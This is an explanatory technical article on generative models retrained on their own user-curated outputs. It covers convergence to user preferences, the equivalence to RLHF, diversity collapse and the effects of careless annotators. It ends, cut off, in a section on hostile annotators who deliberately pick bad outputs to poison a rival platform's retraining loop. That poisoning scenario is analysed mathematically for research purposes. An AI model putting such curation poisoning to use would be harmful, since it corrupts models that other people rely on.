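# Retraining on Curated Data with Noisy or Adversarial Annotators: When Alignment to User Preferences Survives

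## How retraining on chosen outputs pulls a model toward what people prefer

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on a large collection of examples. Developers increasingly train these models on the output of earlier models, partly because human-made data are running short and partly because the web already holds a lot of generated material. People have often kept the outputs they like and left the rest, so the next training set holds a selection of what the old model produced. Researchers call this cycle a self-consuming or retraining loop, and they call the selection step curation.

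If annotators choose outputs honestly, each round of retraining moves the model closer to what they prefer. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved this under a few assumptions in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Real annotators can be careless, inconsistent or hostile, and how much of the result still holds then depends on which step of the proof their choices invalidate.

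The standard example is the image generator Midjourney. A user types a prompt on the chat service Discord, gets four pictures from a bot, and picks one to "upscale" to a higher resolution. For *JourneyDB*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) downloaded the public chat history and assembled 4,692,751 images with their prompts. Ferbach and colleagues point out that only the upscaled pictures enter this dataset, so anyone who trains a model on it is training on people's choices, intentionally or not.

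In practice, the example is a little less clear. Sun and colleagues built the dataset to test how well other models understand generated images, so it doesn't show that Midjourney trains on those images. The click is also probably a weaker sign of liking than it was. According to Midjourney's *Upscalers* page, since version 5 the buttons under the four pictures have only separated the chosen picture from the grid, without enlarging it or using paid computing time. Midjourney also asks users directly to compare images. In *V8 Rating Party!*, a call for help before the release of version 8, the company asked users to choose the more beautiful image in each pair, or skip the pair if they were undecided. It wanted the ratings to help its system learn, which could mean training a separate scoring model rather than retraining the image generator on the chosen pictures.

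### From a choice to a new model

The theory needs a rule for how people choose. Give every output $x$ a score $r(x)$, its reward, which describes how much real users like it. An annotator sees a pool of $K$ outputs and picks the $k$-th with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)}+\dots+e^{r(x_K)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry choice rule, which strictly covers only pairs, as extended to larger pools by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Midjourney's grid has $K=4$ and its rating party had $K=2$. Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. An annotator choosing between two pictures picks the one with the higher reward 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. The rule therefore allows for honest people who sometimes make odd choices, but not for people who want different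 things, because it uses a single fixed reward for everyone. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) drops that assumption and lets a fraction of annotators follow a hostile reward of their own. For now, we assume that everyone follows $r$.

The next step is to train the model on the picked outputs, usually by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model to make those outputs as probable as possible. The theoretical papers idealise this step. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the exact maximum. Under these assumptions, if the picked outputs follow a distribution $q$, the new model's distribution is also $q$, because $p = q$ maximises the average of $\log p(x)$ over draws from $q$. Any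 other $p$ falls short by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to $p$, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero only when they coincide.

Some loops also add reference data in every round, meaning trusted data that is either real or from the initial model. If reference data makes up a share $\alpha$ of the training set, the new model's distribution is $\alpha$ times the reference distribution plus $1-\alpha$ times the distribution of picked outputs. Ferbach and colleagues write this share as $1/(1+\lambda)$. Their main convergence result is for the loop without reference data, where $\alpha=0$.

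What remains is to find the distribution of the picked outputs. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the current model produces $x$. For the picked output to be $x$, one of the $K$ places in the pool must hold $x$, and the annotator must pick that place. Each place holds $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and all $K$ places are alike, so

$$p_{\text{new}}(x)=p(x)\,H(x),\qquad H(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+S}\right],$$

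where $S$ is the sum of $e^r$ over the other $K-1$ outputs in the pool, and the average runs over everything the model might put in those places. Curation multiplies the probability of each output by a factor $H(x)$ that grows with its reward. The fraction without the $K$ is a probability, so $H$ always lies between 0 and $K$. There is a plain reason for the upper limit. The best an output can do is to get picked from every pool in which it appears, and a pool offers it only $K$ chances to appear. The lower limit matters too: $H$ never actually reaches 0, so a single round cannot wipe out an output completely.

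For large pools the expression gets much simpler. Divide the top and the bottom of the fraction by $K$. The output's own term, $e^{r(x)}/K$, shrinks to nothing, and the sum over the others becomes the average of $e^r$ under the current model, by the law of large numbers. This leaves

$$p_{\text{new}}(x)=p(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r}]}.$$

An output gains probability if its $e^r$ is above the model's current average and loses probability if it is below.

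If a model has only two outputs, equally likely at first, and their rewards differ by 1, each round of retraining with a large pool multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output by $e\approx2.72$. The first two rows of the table come from the exact formula for small pools.

| Pool size | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K=2$ | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| $K=4$ | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
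| very large | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

So the large-pool formula gets the direction right but overstates the speed, though not by much at Midjourney's pool size. Falahati and colleagues show that the finite-pool multiplier differs from its limit by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log K/K}$ on the near-optimal outputs. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) treats essentially the same step, drawing $n$ candidates and picking one at random with a tilt toward high reward, and gives a rate of $1/n$ for the gap in KL divergence. Neither rate guarantees a small error at $K=2$.

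For small pools there is a direct guarantee in Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. They scale rewards to lie between −1 and 1 and let a number $\tau$ set how sharply annotators discriminate. If one output's reward exceeds another's by at least $\Delta$, then in each round the odds of the worse output against the better one shrink at least by the factor

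$$1-\frac{(1-e^{-\tau\Delta})(K-1)}{e^{2\tau}+K-1}.$$

With $K=4$, $\tau=1$ and $\Delta=1$, this comes to 0.82, while the actual factor in the first round of the two-output example is 0.47. The guarantee is loose for most models because it has to hold for every possible one, but it shows that small pools slow the loop and never reverse it.

The better output can become the majority even if it starts out rare. Under the large-pool formula, its share passes one half in the fifth round if it starts at 1%, and in the fourteenth if it starts at one in a million. If it starts at exactly zero, it stays there, because the update only multiplies the current share.

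### The convergence theorem and the step that carries it

Ferbach and colleagues assume that the reward has a ceiling $r_*$ among the outputs the initial model can produce, and that the initial model gives some probability to outputs arbitrarily close to that ceiling. Together with honest Bradley–Terry choice, a fixed reward, exact training and no reference data, this is enough for their central inequality:

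$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e^{r}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p}[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

The average of $e^r$ rises in every round by at least a fixed multiple of the variance of $e^r$. The gain depends on variance because picking can only help if the outputs in the pool differ in quality. In the two-output example with $K=2$ and rewards of 1 and 0, the average starts at 1.86, the guaranteed gain is 0.14 and the actual gain is 0.20. For very large pools, *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) gives a sharper bound, the variance divided by the current average. Without annotator noise, this bound is the exact gain, as substituting the large-pool update confirms.

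The theorem is about the average of $e^r$, which gives extra weight to outputs people like very much. In the honest loop, the plain average of $r$ also rises, because the multiplier $H$ increases with $r$ and so raises the average of any increasing function of $r$. With corrupted annotators, $H$ may not increase with $r$, and the two averages can move in opposite directions.

The average of $e^r$ can never exceed $e^{r_*}$, so its gains over all rounds have a finite total. By the inequality, each gain is at least a fixed multiple of the variance, so the variances also have a finite total and must go to zero. Eventually, almost everything the model produces has the same reward.

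Vanishing reward variance alone would still let the model settle on uniformly mediocre outputs. Ferbach and colleagues prove that any distribution whose outputs all have the same reward is a fixed point, because picking among equally good pictures changes nothing. A lemma in their appendix rules out the mediocre fixed points by showing that the probability of the top outputs never shrinks.

For the proof, let an output be "top" if its reward is above some threshold, which can be any value. If a pool of $K$ outputs contains $k$ top ones, a uniformly random pick is a top output with probability $k/K$. An honest annotator picks a top output at least as often, because every top output carries a larger weight $e^r$ than every other output in the pool. For example, if two of four outputs are top and each has a reward 1 higher than the other two, the annotator picks a top output 73% of the time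 instead of 50%. Averaged over all the pools the model might generate, the share of top outputs after the round is therefore at least what it was before.

This keeps the probability of the top outputs above a fixed positive level. As long as the average of $e^r$ stays at least some fixed distance below its maximum, $e^{r_*}$, the variance of $e^r$ also stays above a fixed positive level, so each round raises the average by at least a fixed amount. That can happen only finitely many times, so the average converges to $e^{r_*}$.

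Corruption breaks this step, because the argument needs the top outputs to carry the larger weights in *every* pool, and an annotator who follows some other score may give them the smaller weights. In the pool just described, someone with exactly reversed preferences picks a top output 27% of the time, less often than a random choice would. With enough choices like that, the share of top outputs can fall, and nothing in the rest of the proof rules out the model settling somewhere worse.

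Ferbach and colleagues identify the exact limit under one further assumption, that the initial model puts positive probability on outputs with reward exactly $r_*$. The model then converges to the initial model restricted to those outputs and rescaled. Outputs with the same reward get the same multiplier, so those that tie for best keep their original proportions. For example, if exactly two outputs tie for best and start at 10% and 30%, they finish at 25% and 75%. The assumption fails, for instance, when a single point in a continuous space is best. In that case the average of $e^r$ still converges to its ceiling, but there is no limiting distribution of this kind. Zhao and colleagues later extended the convergence result to annotators with random individual tastes, provided the randomness meets certain conditions, which matter a good deal when annotators are careless.

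In the idealised loop, curation only redistributes probability among the outputs the initial model can produce. Real training differs in two ways. A neural network generalises, so it may start producing outputs that were absent from its training set. It also trains on a finite sample, so it can miss rare outputs. Suppose the best output has a probability of one in a million and each round generates 50,000 candidates. That output would dominate by round fourteen in the idealised loop, but in an actual run there is about a 95% chance that no annotator sees it in the first round.

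### Equivalence to reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers already have an explicit method for moving a model toward people's preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a reward model to human comparisons. Then they adjust the generative model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The number $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. The best $\pi$ has a closed form, for which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation: set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(x)$ to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, and the result is $\log\pi(x)=\log\pi_0(x)+r(x)/\beta+\text{constant}$. In other words, $\pi(x)$ is proportional to $\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$.

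Applying the large-pool update $t$ times makes $p_t(x)$ proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$, because each round multiplies by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales. This matches the earlier expression when $\beta=1/t$. Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising, and it is, because the model was trained only on the outputs people preferred. Nobody wrote down a reward, fitted a reward model or told the model which outputs people had rejected.

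The equivalence is exact only for very large pools. In the two-output example, three rounds with $K=4$ bring the odds to about 10 to 1. Very large pools would reach those odds in 2.3 rounds, so the matching $\beta$ is 0.43 rather than 0.33. With $K=2$, the matching $\beta$ is 0.67. Smaller pools therefore act like a heavier penalty, and Ferbach and colleagues also describe small $K$ as a form of regularisation.

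In RLHF the developer fixes $\beta$, but in the retraining loop the effective penalty falls to a half, a third, then a quarter of its initial value as the rounds go by. The only way to keep it from falling is to stop retraining or add reference data. With enough reference data, Ferbach and colleagues can bound how far the model drifts. The exponent $t\,r(x)$ also amplifies mistakes. If people's choices overrate some output by 0.1 on the reward scale, then after 30 rounds its log-odds are too high by 3, making it about twenty times as likely relative to the others as it should be.

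### Lost diversity, and a model that draws only airplanes

In the limit, retraining eliminates every output except the best, including ones people liked nearly as much. But the smaller the difference in reward, the longer this takes. With a reward gap of 1, the large-pool loop needs about three rounds to raise the better of two outputs from 50% to 95%. With a gap of 0.01, it needs nearly 300. So the theorem's limit may be a poor guide for a developer who retrains five times, at least when the outputs are close in quality.

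Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. They first trained an image generator on the 50,000 training images. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500 by simulating people's $K$-way choices. The reward was 5 times the probability of "airplane" according to a separate image classifier with 92.39% test accuracy. A picture with probability 1 therefore carried about 148 times the weight of one with probability 0. Over ten rounds the average reward rose steadily and the model's output collapsed to airplanes.

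The pool size limits how quickly retraining can shift the model. If 10% of the pictures show airplanes, a pool of two contains at least one airplane 19% of the time, and a pool of four does 34% of the time. Even the most extreme preference for airplanes can't raise their share above those percentages in one round.

The airplane run confirms the mechanism under favorable conditions, with a strong reward, a fixed scoring rule, and a choice between pictures of entirely different things. Midjourney's users instead choose among four images generated from the same prompt. Someone who asked for a dog cannot choose an airplane, so the collapse there would probably happen within each prompt, toward one way of drawing a dog.

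In a second experiment, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded pictures for the classifier's confidence in its most likely class. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the class proportions still grew more and more uneven because the classifier's confidence is higher for some classes than others. Three independent runs gave similar curves. When they mixed real images back in, the proportions stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

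The reward $r$ reflects the preferences of the people who choose the outputs, so retraining can work as intended and still converge to the tastes of only that group. Ferbach and colleagues cite the documentation of Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of human-rated generated images, which warns that the raters were mostly from Western, educated, rich countries. They suspect the same of JourneyDB.

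### Four things "alignment survives" can mean

With honest annotators and no reference data, the retraining loop aligns the model with user preferences in every sense one could want, so the exact definition of "aligned" matters little. When some annotators are corrupted, results that sound alike concern different kinds of alignment, and at least four of these need separate names. In each, the genuine optimum is the output, or set of outputs, with the highest genuine reward among those the initial model can produce.

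- **Next-round improvement.** The average of $e^r$ is at least as high after the coming round as before it.
- **Full convergence.** In the long run all probability ends up on the genuine optimum.
- **Coexistence with a majority.** The model settles on a stable mixture in which the genuine optimum holds most of the probability and outputs favoured by the corrupted annotators hold the rest. Falahati and colleagues prove that stable mixtures do arise when choices alternate between two sufficiently different rewards.
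- **No worse than the reference.** The final model's average of $e^r$ is at least that of the reference data, or of the initial model if there are none.

A model can improve every round and still not converge to the optimum, because the gains can shrink until it stalls well short. It can also converge despite getting worse in some rounds. Suppose hostile annotators dominate the first ten rounds and then leave. The average falls during those rounds, but the multiplier never reaches zero, so the genuine optimum still has some probability when the honest annotators take over, and the original theorem applies from there. This argument holds in the exact mathematics, but with finite samples a rare optimum might be lost.

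Retraining that mixes in reference data almost by definition cannot converge fully to the optimum, because each round adds back a fixed share of everything in those data. The goal can instead be a model that puts most of its probability on the optimum, or one that is no worse than the reference.

A model can meet that last standard and still lose the output people like best. Suppose three outputs have rewards 2, 1 and 0 and start with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%, which gives an average $e^r$ of 1.81. If corrupted annotators push the model entirely onto the middle output, the average rises to 2.72, but the output people like best now has zero probability. This loss of the true optimum is a reversal, and a guarantee that compares only averages cannot rule it out.

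## Careless and inconsistent annotators

Suppose an annotator is asked to pick the best of four pictures of a dog. They might click on one without looking, or prefer the second picture but click on the third by mistake. They might look carefully but judge one picture a bit too kindly and another too harshly, and make different errors the next day. Or they might consistently prefer watercolours to photographs.

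Researchers call all of these noise, and they look much alike in a dataset of picks, but they affect the retraining loop very differently. Random clicks only slow it down, and so do mistaken clicks, up to a limit. Temporary errors of judgement can make the loop converge to the wrong output, and lasting differences of taste can leave it with a permanent mixture of outputs.

### Picking at random

Let $u$ be the share of picks that people make at random. A random picker chooses each of the $K$ places in the pool equally often, so their picks have the same distribution as the model's own output, which amounts to a multiplier of 1. Everyone else still applies the honest multiplier $H(x)$. The new model is therefore

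$$p_{\text{new}}(x)=p(x)\,\bigl[u+(1-u)\,H(x)\bigr].$$

Since $H$ increases with the genuine reward, the whole bracket does too, as long as $u$ is below 1. The argument about top outputs also still holds, because it only requires that annotators pick them at least as often as a random choice would. Each round raises the average of $e^r$ by $1-u$ times the increase that honest annotators would produce from the same starting point. The loop therefore still converges fully to the genuine optimum, for any pool size and any random share below 100%.

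It can take a lot longer, though. Suppose the best output already has nearly all the probability, and a rival has a reward 1 lower. With very large pools, the rival's share is multiplied each round by $u+(1-u)e^{-1}$. The last column of the table is for a rival so bad that no attentive annotator ever picks it.

| Share of random picks | Factor per round, reward gap of 1 | Rounds to shrink the rival a thousandfold | The same for a worthless rival |
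|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 7 | 1 |
| one half | 0.68 | 18 | 10 |
| nine tenths | 0.94 | 106 | 66 |

If half the picks are random, even a picture of pure static keeps at least half its share from one round to the next. Random picks slow the early rise of the best output less than they slow the final removal of worse ones. While the best output is rare, its share grows by a factor of 2.72 per round with no random picks, 1.86 when half are random and 1.17 when nine tenths are. With nine tenths random, the early rise is about six times slower and the final removal about fifteen times slower. The early rise is still riskier in practice, because a finite sample could miss the best output in each extra round that it stays rare.

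### Recording the opposite of one's choice

Now suppose annotators compare two outputs, decide honestly, and sometimes record the wrong one. If they prefer $x$ to $y$ with the usual Bradley–Terry probability, a reversed label puts $x$ in the training set with probability

$$1-\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}}=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}}=\frac{e^{-r(x)}}{e^{-r(x)}+e^{-r(y)}}.$$

The last expression is the Bradley–Terry rule with reward $-r$. So for pairs, a slip of the finger has the same effect as an honest choice by someone with exactly opposite preferences. An output's multiplier under honest choice is $H$, and under reversed labels it is $2-H$, because exactly one of the two candidates goes into the training set. If a share $m$ of labels are reversed, the multiplier is

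$$(1-m)H(x)+m\,(2-H(x))=1+(1-2m)\,(H(x)-1).$$

The better output keeps gaining while $m$ is below one half. At one half nothing changes, and above it retraining moves towards the output people like least. The multiplier with random pickers, written in the same form, is $1+(1-u)(H-1)$, so one reversed label does exactly as much damage as two random ones. With a reward gap of 1 and pools of two, shrinking a rival output's probability a thousandfold takes about 11 rounds without reversals, 26 if a quarter of labels are reversed, and 146 if 45% are.

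With four pictures there is no single opposite to record. A mistaken click probably lands on any of the other three. If it lands on each of the other $K-1$ candidates equally often, the multiplier becomes

$$1+\Bigl(1-\frac{K}{K-1}\,m\Bigr)(H(x)-1),$$

so at $K=4$ the better output still gains until three quarters of the clicks are mistaken. Accidental clicks are therefore less dangerous in larger pools, though someone who deliberately picks the worst of four is another matter. All this assumes that the recorded outputs go straight into the training set. Fitting a reward model to the labels first changes the arithmetic.

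### Fresh error on each candidate

Even careful annotators sometimes misjudge outputs. Zhao and colleagues model this by giving each candidate $x$ in a pool a random error $\varepsilon(x)$, so the annotator chooses as if the candidate's reward were $r(x)+\varepsilon(x)$. They draw the errors independently for every candidate and comparison, but some outputs can have larger or more lopsided errors than others.

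In a very large pool, the errors of an output's competitors average out, but its own error does not. The chance of a pick is proportional to $e^{r(x)+\varepsilon(x)}$, and averaging this over the output's own error gives

$$Q(x)=e^{r(x)}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\varepsilon(x)}\bigr],\qquad p_{\text{new}}(x)=p(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{\mathbb{E}_p[Q]}.$$

This is the large-pool update for honest annotators, with $Q$ in place of $e^r$. The loop therefore maximises $Q$, which matches what users want only if the same outputs maximise both $Q$ and $r$.

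If the error has the same distribution for every output, $Q$ is a constant times $e^r$, so the same outputs maximize both. For this case, Zhao and colleagues prove convergence to the true optimum for any pool size of two or more, provided the initial model gives the optimum some probability. The variance inequality of Ferbach and colleagues fails when annotators make errors, so the proof uses the multiplier of the best outputs instead. This multiplier is at least 1 in every round, and the product of the multipliers over all rounds is finite because the best outputs' total probability can't exceed 1. The multipliers must therefore approach 1. But while the average of $e^r$ stays a fixed distance below its maximum, the best outputs face weak competition and their multiplier stays a fixed distance above 1. The average must therefore approach its maximum.

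If the error varies by output, Zhao and colleagues prove convergence only for infinitely large pools. The limit is then the initial model restricted to the outputs with the highest $Q$, which may not be the ones with the highest $r$. They do not settle whether retraining converges with finite pools, but think it plausible that sufficiently uneven errors could prevent convergence.

It doesn't take a strange error to separate the two maxima. Suppose errors follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and variance $v$. Then $\mathbb{E}[e^{\varepsilon}]=e^{v/2}$, so

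$$\log Q = r+\frac{v}{2}.$$

Suppose a steady picture has $r=1$ and annotators always judge it correctly, while a disputed picture has $r=0.7$ and an error variance of 1. The values of $\log Q$ are then 1 and 1.2, which reverses their order even though no annotator is hostile and the errors average to zero. If the two pictures start with equal shares, the disputed one leads by about 20 to 1 after fifteen rounds, and its share eventually approaches 1.

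High and low errors don't cancel after exponentiation. An error of $+1$ multiplies a picture's weight by 2.72 and an error of $-1$ multiplies it by 0.37, so the average multiplier is 1.54 rather than 1. In a large pool almost every candidate loses anyway, so underrating a picture has little effect, while overrating it can make it win.

The effect is weaker in smaller pools. When annotators choose between two pictures and their errors are symmetric, the better picture always wins more than half the time. In this example, the steady picture beats the disputed one in about 56% of comparisons. In pools of four, the size Midjourney uses, steady pictures still win more than their share whatever the mix. Annotators pick a steady picture 27% of the time when one of the four is steady, 52% when two are, and 76% when three are. In pools of ten, however, a disputed picture that starts out rare gains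 about 6% per round.

With an error variance of 1, the disputed picture can spread from a small share despite having a lower reward than the steady one, provided the gap is less than 0.5 in very large pools or about 0.2 in pools of four. In pairs, it cannot spread if its reward is lower. A developer who moves from two candidates to many gets faster convergence, but also gives output-dependent errors more influence over where the model ends up.

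Some engineers already assume that errors vary by output. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which images people prefer. The model gives each image a bell curve of possible scores with its own width, because with a single score per image, its predictions would be equally confident for easy and contested comparisons. Their formula covers pairs, where symmetric errors are harmless, but the widths would matter in a retraining loop with larger pools.

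### Stable differences of taste

Zhao and colleagues intend their error term to cover differences between people as well as slips by one person. But they draw it independently for each candidate, while a person's taste affects similar candidates in the same way. Someone who loves watercolours will favour every watercolour in the pool. Under independent errors, the same person could give opposite verdicts on two nearly identical watercolours.

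Choice theorists have long distinguished independent errors from differences in taste between people. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains that independent errors from the bell-like Gumbel distribution lead to the Bradley–Terry rule. That rule implies that the ratio between two options' chances of being chosen never depends on what else is on offer. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) notes that the rule gives wrong predictions about new sets of options when a person's liking for one option is correlated with their liking for another. The usual repair is the mixed logit model, which gives each person fixed tastes and averages over people. According to *MixDPO* (2026), this model can approximate nearly any pattern of choice by people who pick what they like best.

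In the retraining loop, the difference comes down to where one takes the average. Let person $j$ have reward $r_j$ and make a share $w_j$ of the picks. For very large pools, the multipliers are

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sum_j w_j\,e^{r_j(x)}}{\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r_j}]}}_{\text{fresh error}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\sum_j w_j\,\frac{e^{r_j(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r_j}]}}_{\text{stable taste}}.$$

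On the left, the denominator is the same for every output, so the numerator gives the outputs a fixed ranking. On the right, each person has their own denominator, which changes as the model changes. An output's advantage then depends on what the model already produces, and the loop does not maximise the average of any fixed score per output.

For example, suppose 90% of people give output A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, while the other 10% give A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 4. If these differences were fresh errors for each candidate, $Q$ would be 2.5 for A and 6.4 for B. A tenth of the B candidates in every pool would get a very large weight, so the odds of B against A would grow about 2.5-fold each round until B replaced A entirely. With stable taste, B gets that weight only when one of its enthusiasts is choosing, which happens in one pool out of ten, and that person still makes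 only one pick per pool, however strongly they prefer B. The mixture is then stable at 86% A and 14% B, where both multipliers equal 1.

The large-pool loop does still climb something, namely

$$\sum_j w_j \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r_j}].$$

Because the logarithm is concave, each round raises this sum by at least the KL divergence from the new model to the old one. But the sum is a property of the whole distribution rather than an average of one score, and because of the logarithm it tends to be higher when everybody gets something. Coexistence is therefore a natural outcome and not necessarily a sign that anything has gone wrong.

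Smaller pools favour the majority. In the same example with pools of four, annotators who see one B and three As pick the B only 19% of the time, less than the 25% expected by chance. They also pick B less often than chance in pools with two or three Bs, so the model ends up producing only A. With pairs, an output's multiplier is twice its average chance of beating a rival from the current model. This resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard reward models fitted to pooled comparisons also rank options by Borda count.

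The loop can't be expected to converge to whatever has the highest average reward across people, which is A in this example, because pooled picks don't reveal that ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with two or more types of user, no method can learn it from comparisons without information about who made which choice. So when tastes differ, "the genuine optimum" depends partly on a decision about how to weigh people, and if a developer keeps only the chosen outputs, the pool size determines that weighting.

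### How often annotators disagree

Agreement rates vary a great deal with the task:

- **Images.** In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared the same 400 pairs of images. When two annotators both had a preference, they agreed 83.8% of the time.
- **Larger image datasets.** Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% in their own dataset and 59.9% in its predecessor. They first tested annotators against the verdicts of 20 professional artists, who themselves reached only 80%.
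- **Chat answers.** In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 63% of their disagreements, one person saw a tie and the other had a preference.
- **Persuasive arguments.** In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who had passed two attention checks agreed on which argument was more persuasive only 56% of the time.

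These agreement figures can't be read as error rates. Two honest annotators with identical rewards would agree only 61% of the time on a pair whose rewards differ by 1, because the Bradley–Terry rule allows each of them to sometimes choose the lower-reward item. If every image pair in the 83.8% result were equally hard and people departed from the consensus independently, each person would depart from it about 9% of the time. The same calculation gives about a third for the persuasion result. Both rates are well below one half, the threshold at which reversed labels would reverse the effect of retraining, but agreement alone can't show whether the departures come from carelessness or differences in taste.

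Asking why annotators disagreed can help separate carelessness from differences in taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets of chat answers in which several people judged each pair. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They reviewed samples of these pairs by hand and traced most of the disagreement to things like length, format or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24% of the sampled cases, respectively. Most of the disagreement that a developer might dismiss as noise in such data therefore probably reflects taste or different readings of the question.

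Inconsistency can also be measured by comparing one person's ratings of the same or similar items. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this and counted a difference of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. In PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, the items were identical or nearly so, and 19.9% of the rating pairs were inconsistent. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, nobody rated the same prompt twice. There, 35.7% of the rating pairs were inconsistent, but in four of the seven prompt pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other, so some of the differences were justified. On the three pairs that were paraphrases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. Demographic and psychological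 traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't easily screen such people out in advance.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. But if careless annotators really are more lenient towards harmful content, their errors on it don't average to zero. Such errors raise the content's $Q$ directly, even when they don't vary, and collecting more picks from the same people wouldn't help. These were ratings of single items, though, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between concrete outputs can be easier.

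The best recent evidence on stable taste in images comes from *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026). Higashi reanalysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters to test whether people differ only in how much they care about shared standards or whether some have the opposite preference. For faces, people differed almost entirely in how much they cared. In one dataset, 60 people each rated 5,500 faces, and none had preferences opposite to the population's overall. For artworks, 28% of 553 raters had the opposite preference to the population on the main dimension, which ran from abstract to figurative art. These raters were the tail of a wide distribution of taste that crossed zero, rather than a separate group.

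That share, 28% in the first sample, varies between populations. On a stricter measure, 3.1% of 129 students in Japan and China who rated artworks from the same collection had preferences that ran against their population's, compared with 9.6% of the first sample. So the same image generator could settle on a mixture of styles with one group of annotators and on a single style with another.

Annotators' tastes can affect the retraining loop only if the answers they choose from differ in ways they disagree about. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had 15,000 people in five countries choose among four chatbot answers, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when the researchers sampled four answers from ordinary language models in the usual way, 60–80%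 of the sets contained no answer that leaned towards traditional values or towards economic and physical security. Annotators who wanted such an answer would have had to pick another, and the retraining loop would have counted that choice as their preference.

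## Hostile annotators: the covariance condition

A hostile annotator, unlike a careless one, is trying to steer the model. Wei and Zhang imagine two platforms that compete for the same users, such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. One sends people to the other's site to pick bad outputs on purpose, so that the rival trains its next model on them. The scenario is hypothetical, but the attacker needs only the buttons every user can click, not access to the rival's servers or training data. The attacker can learn which outputs are bad by asking its own customers, because Wei and Zhang assume that both platforms' users have the same tastes.

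They conclude that the loop withstands the attack if the hostile and genuine rewards are positively correlated, and may fail if the correlation is negative. For very large pools, the sign of this correlation helps predict the next round, but it doesn't determine where the model ends up. For small pools, even a next-round prediction based on the sign can be wrong.

### Two groups of annotators, one update

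Suppose a share $\varphi$ of choices follows the hostile reward $s$, and the rest follow the genuine reward $r$. From a pool of $K$ outputs, the $k$-th then goes into the training set with probability

$$(1-\varphi)\,\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_j e^{r(x_j)}}+\varphi\,\frac{e^{s(x_k)}}{\sum_j e^{s(x_j)}}.$$

Wei and Zhang let both $\varphi$ and $s$ change from round to round, so the attacker can adapt as the model changes. They describe $\varphi$ as the share of malicious users, but in the formula it is the share of choices. The two differ if malicious users make more choices than ordinary users. If 5% of users are malicious and each makes ten times as many choices as an ordinary user, $\varphi$ is 34%.

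The multiplier for honest annotators applies to each group separately. If $H_r$ is the multiplier for people who follow $r$ and $H_s$ the one for people who follow $s$, the new model is $p_{\text{new}}(x)=p(x)\,[(1-\varphi)H_r(x)+\varphi H_s(x)]$. For very large pools this becomes Wei and Zhang's Lemma 3.1:

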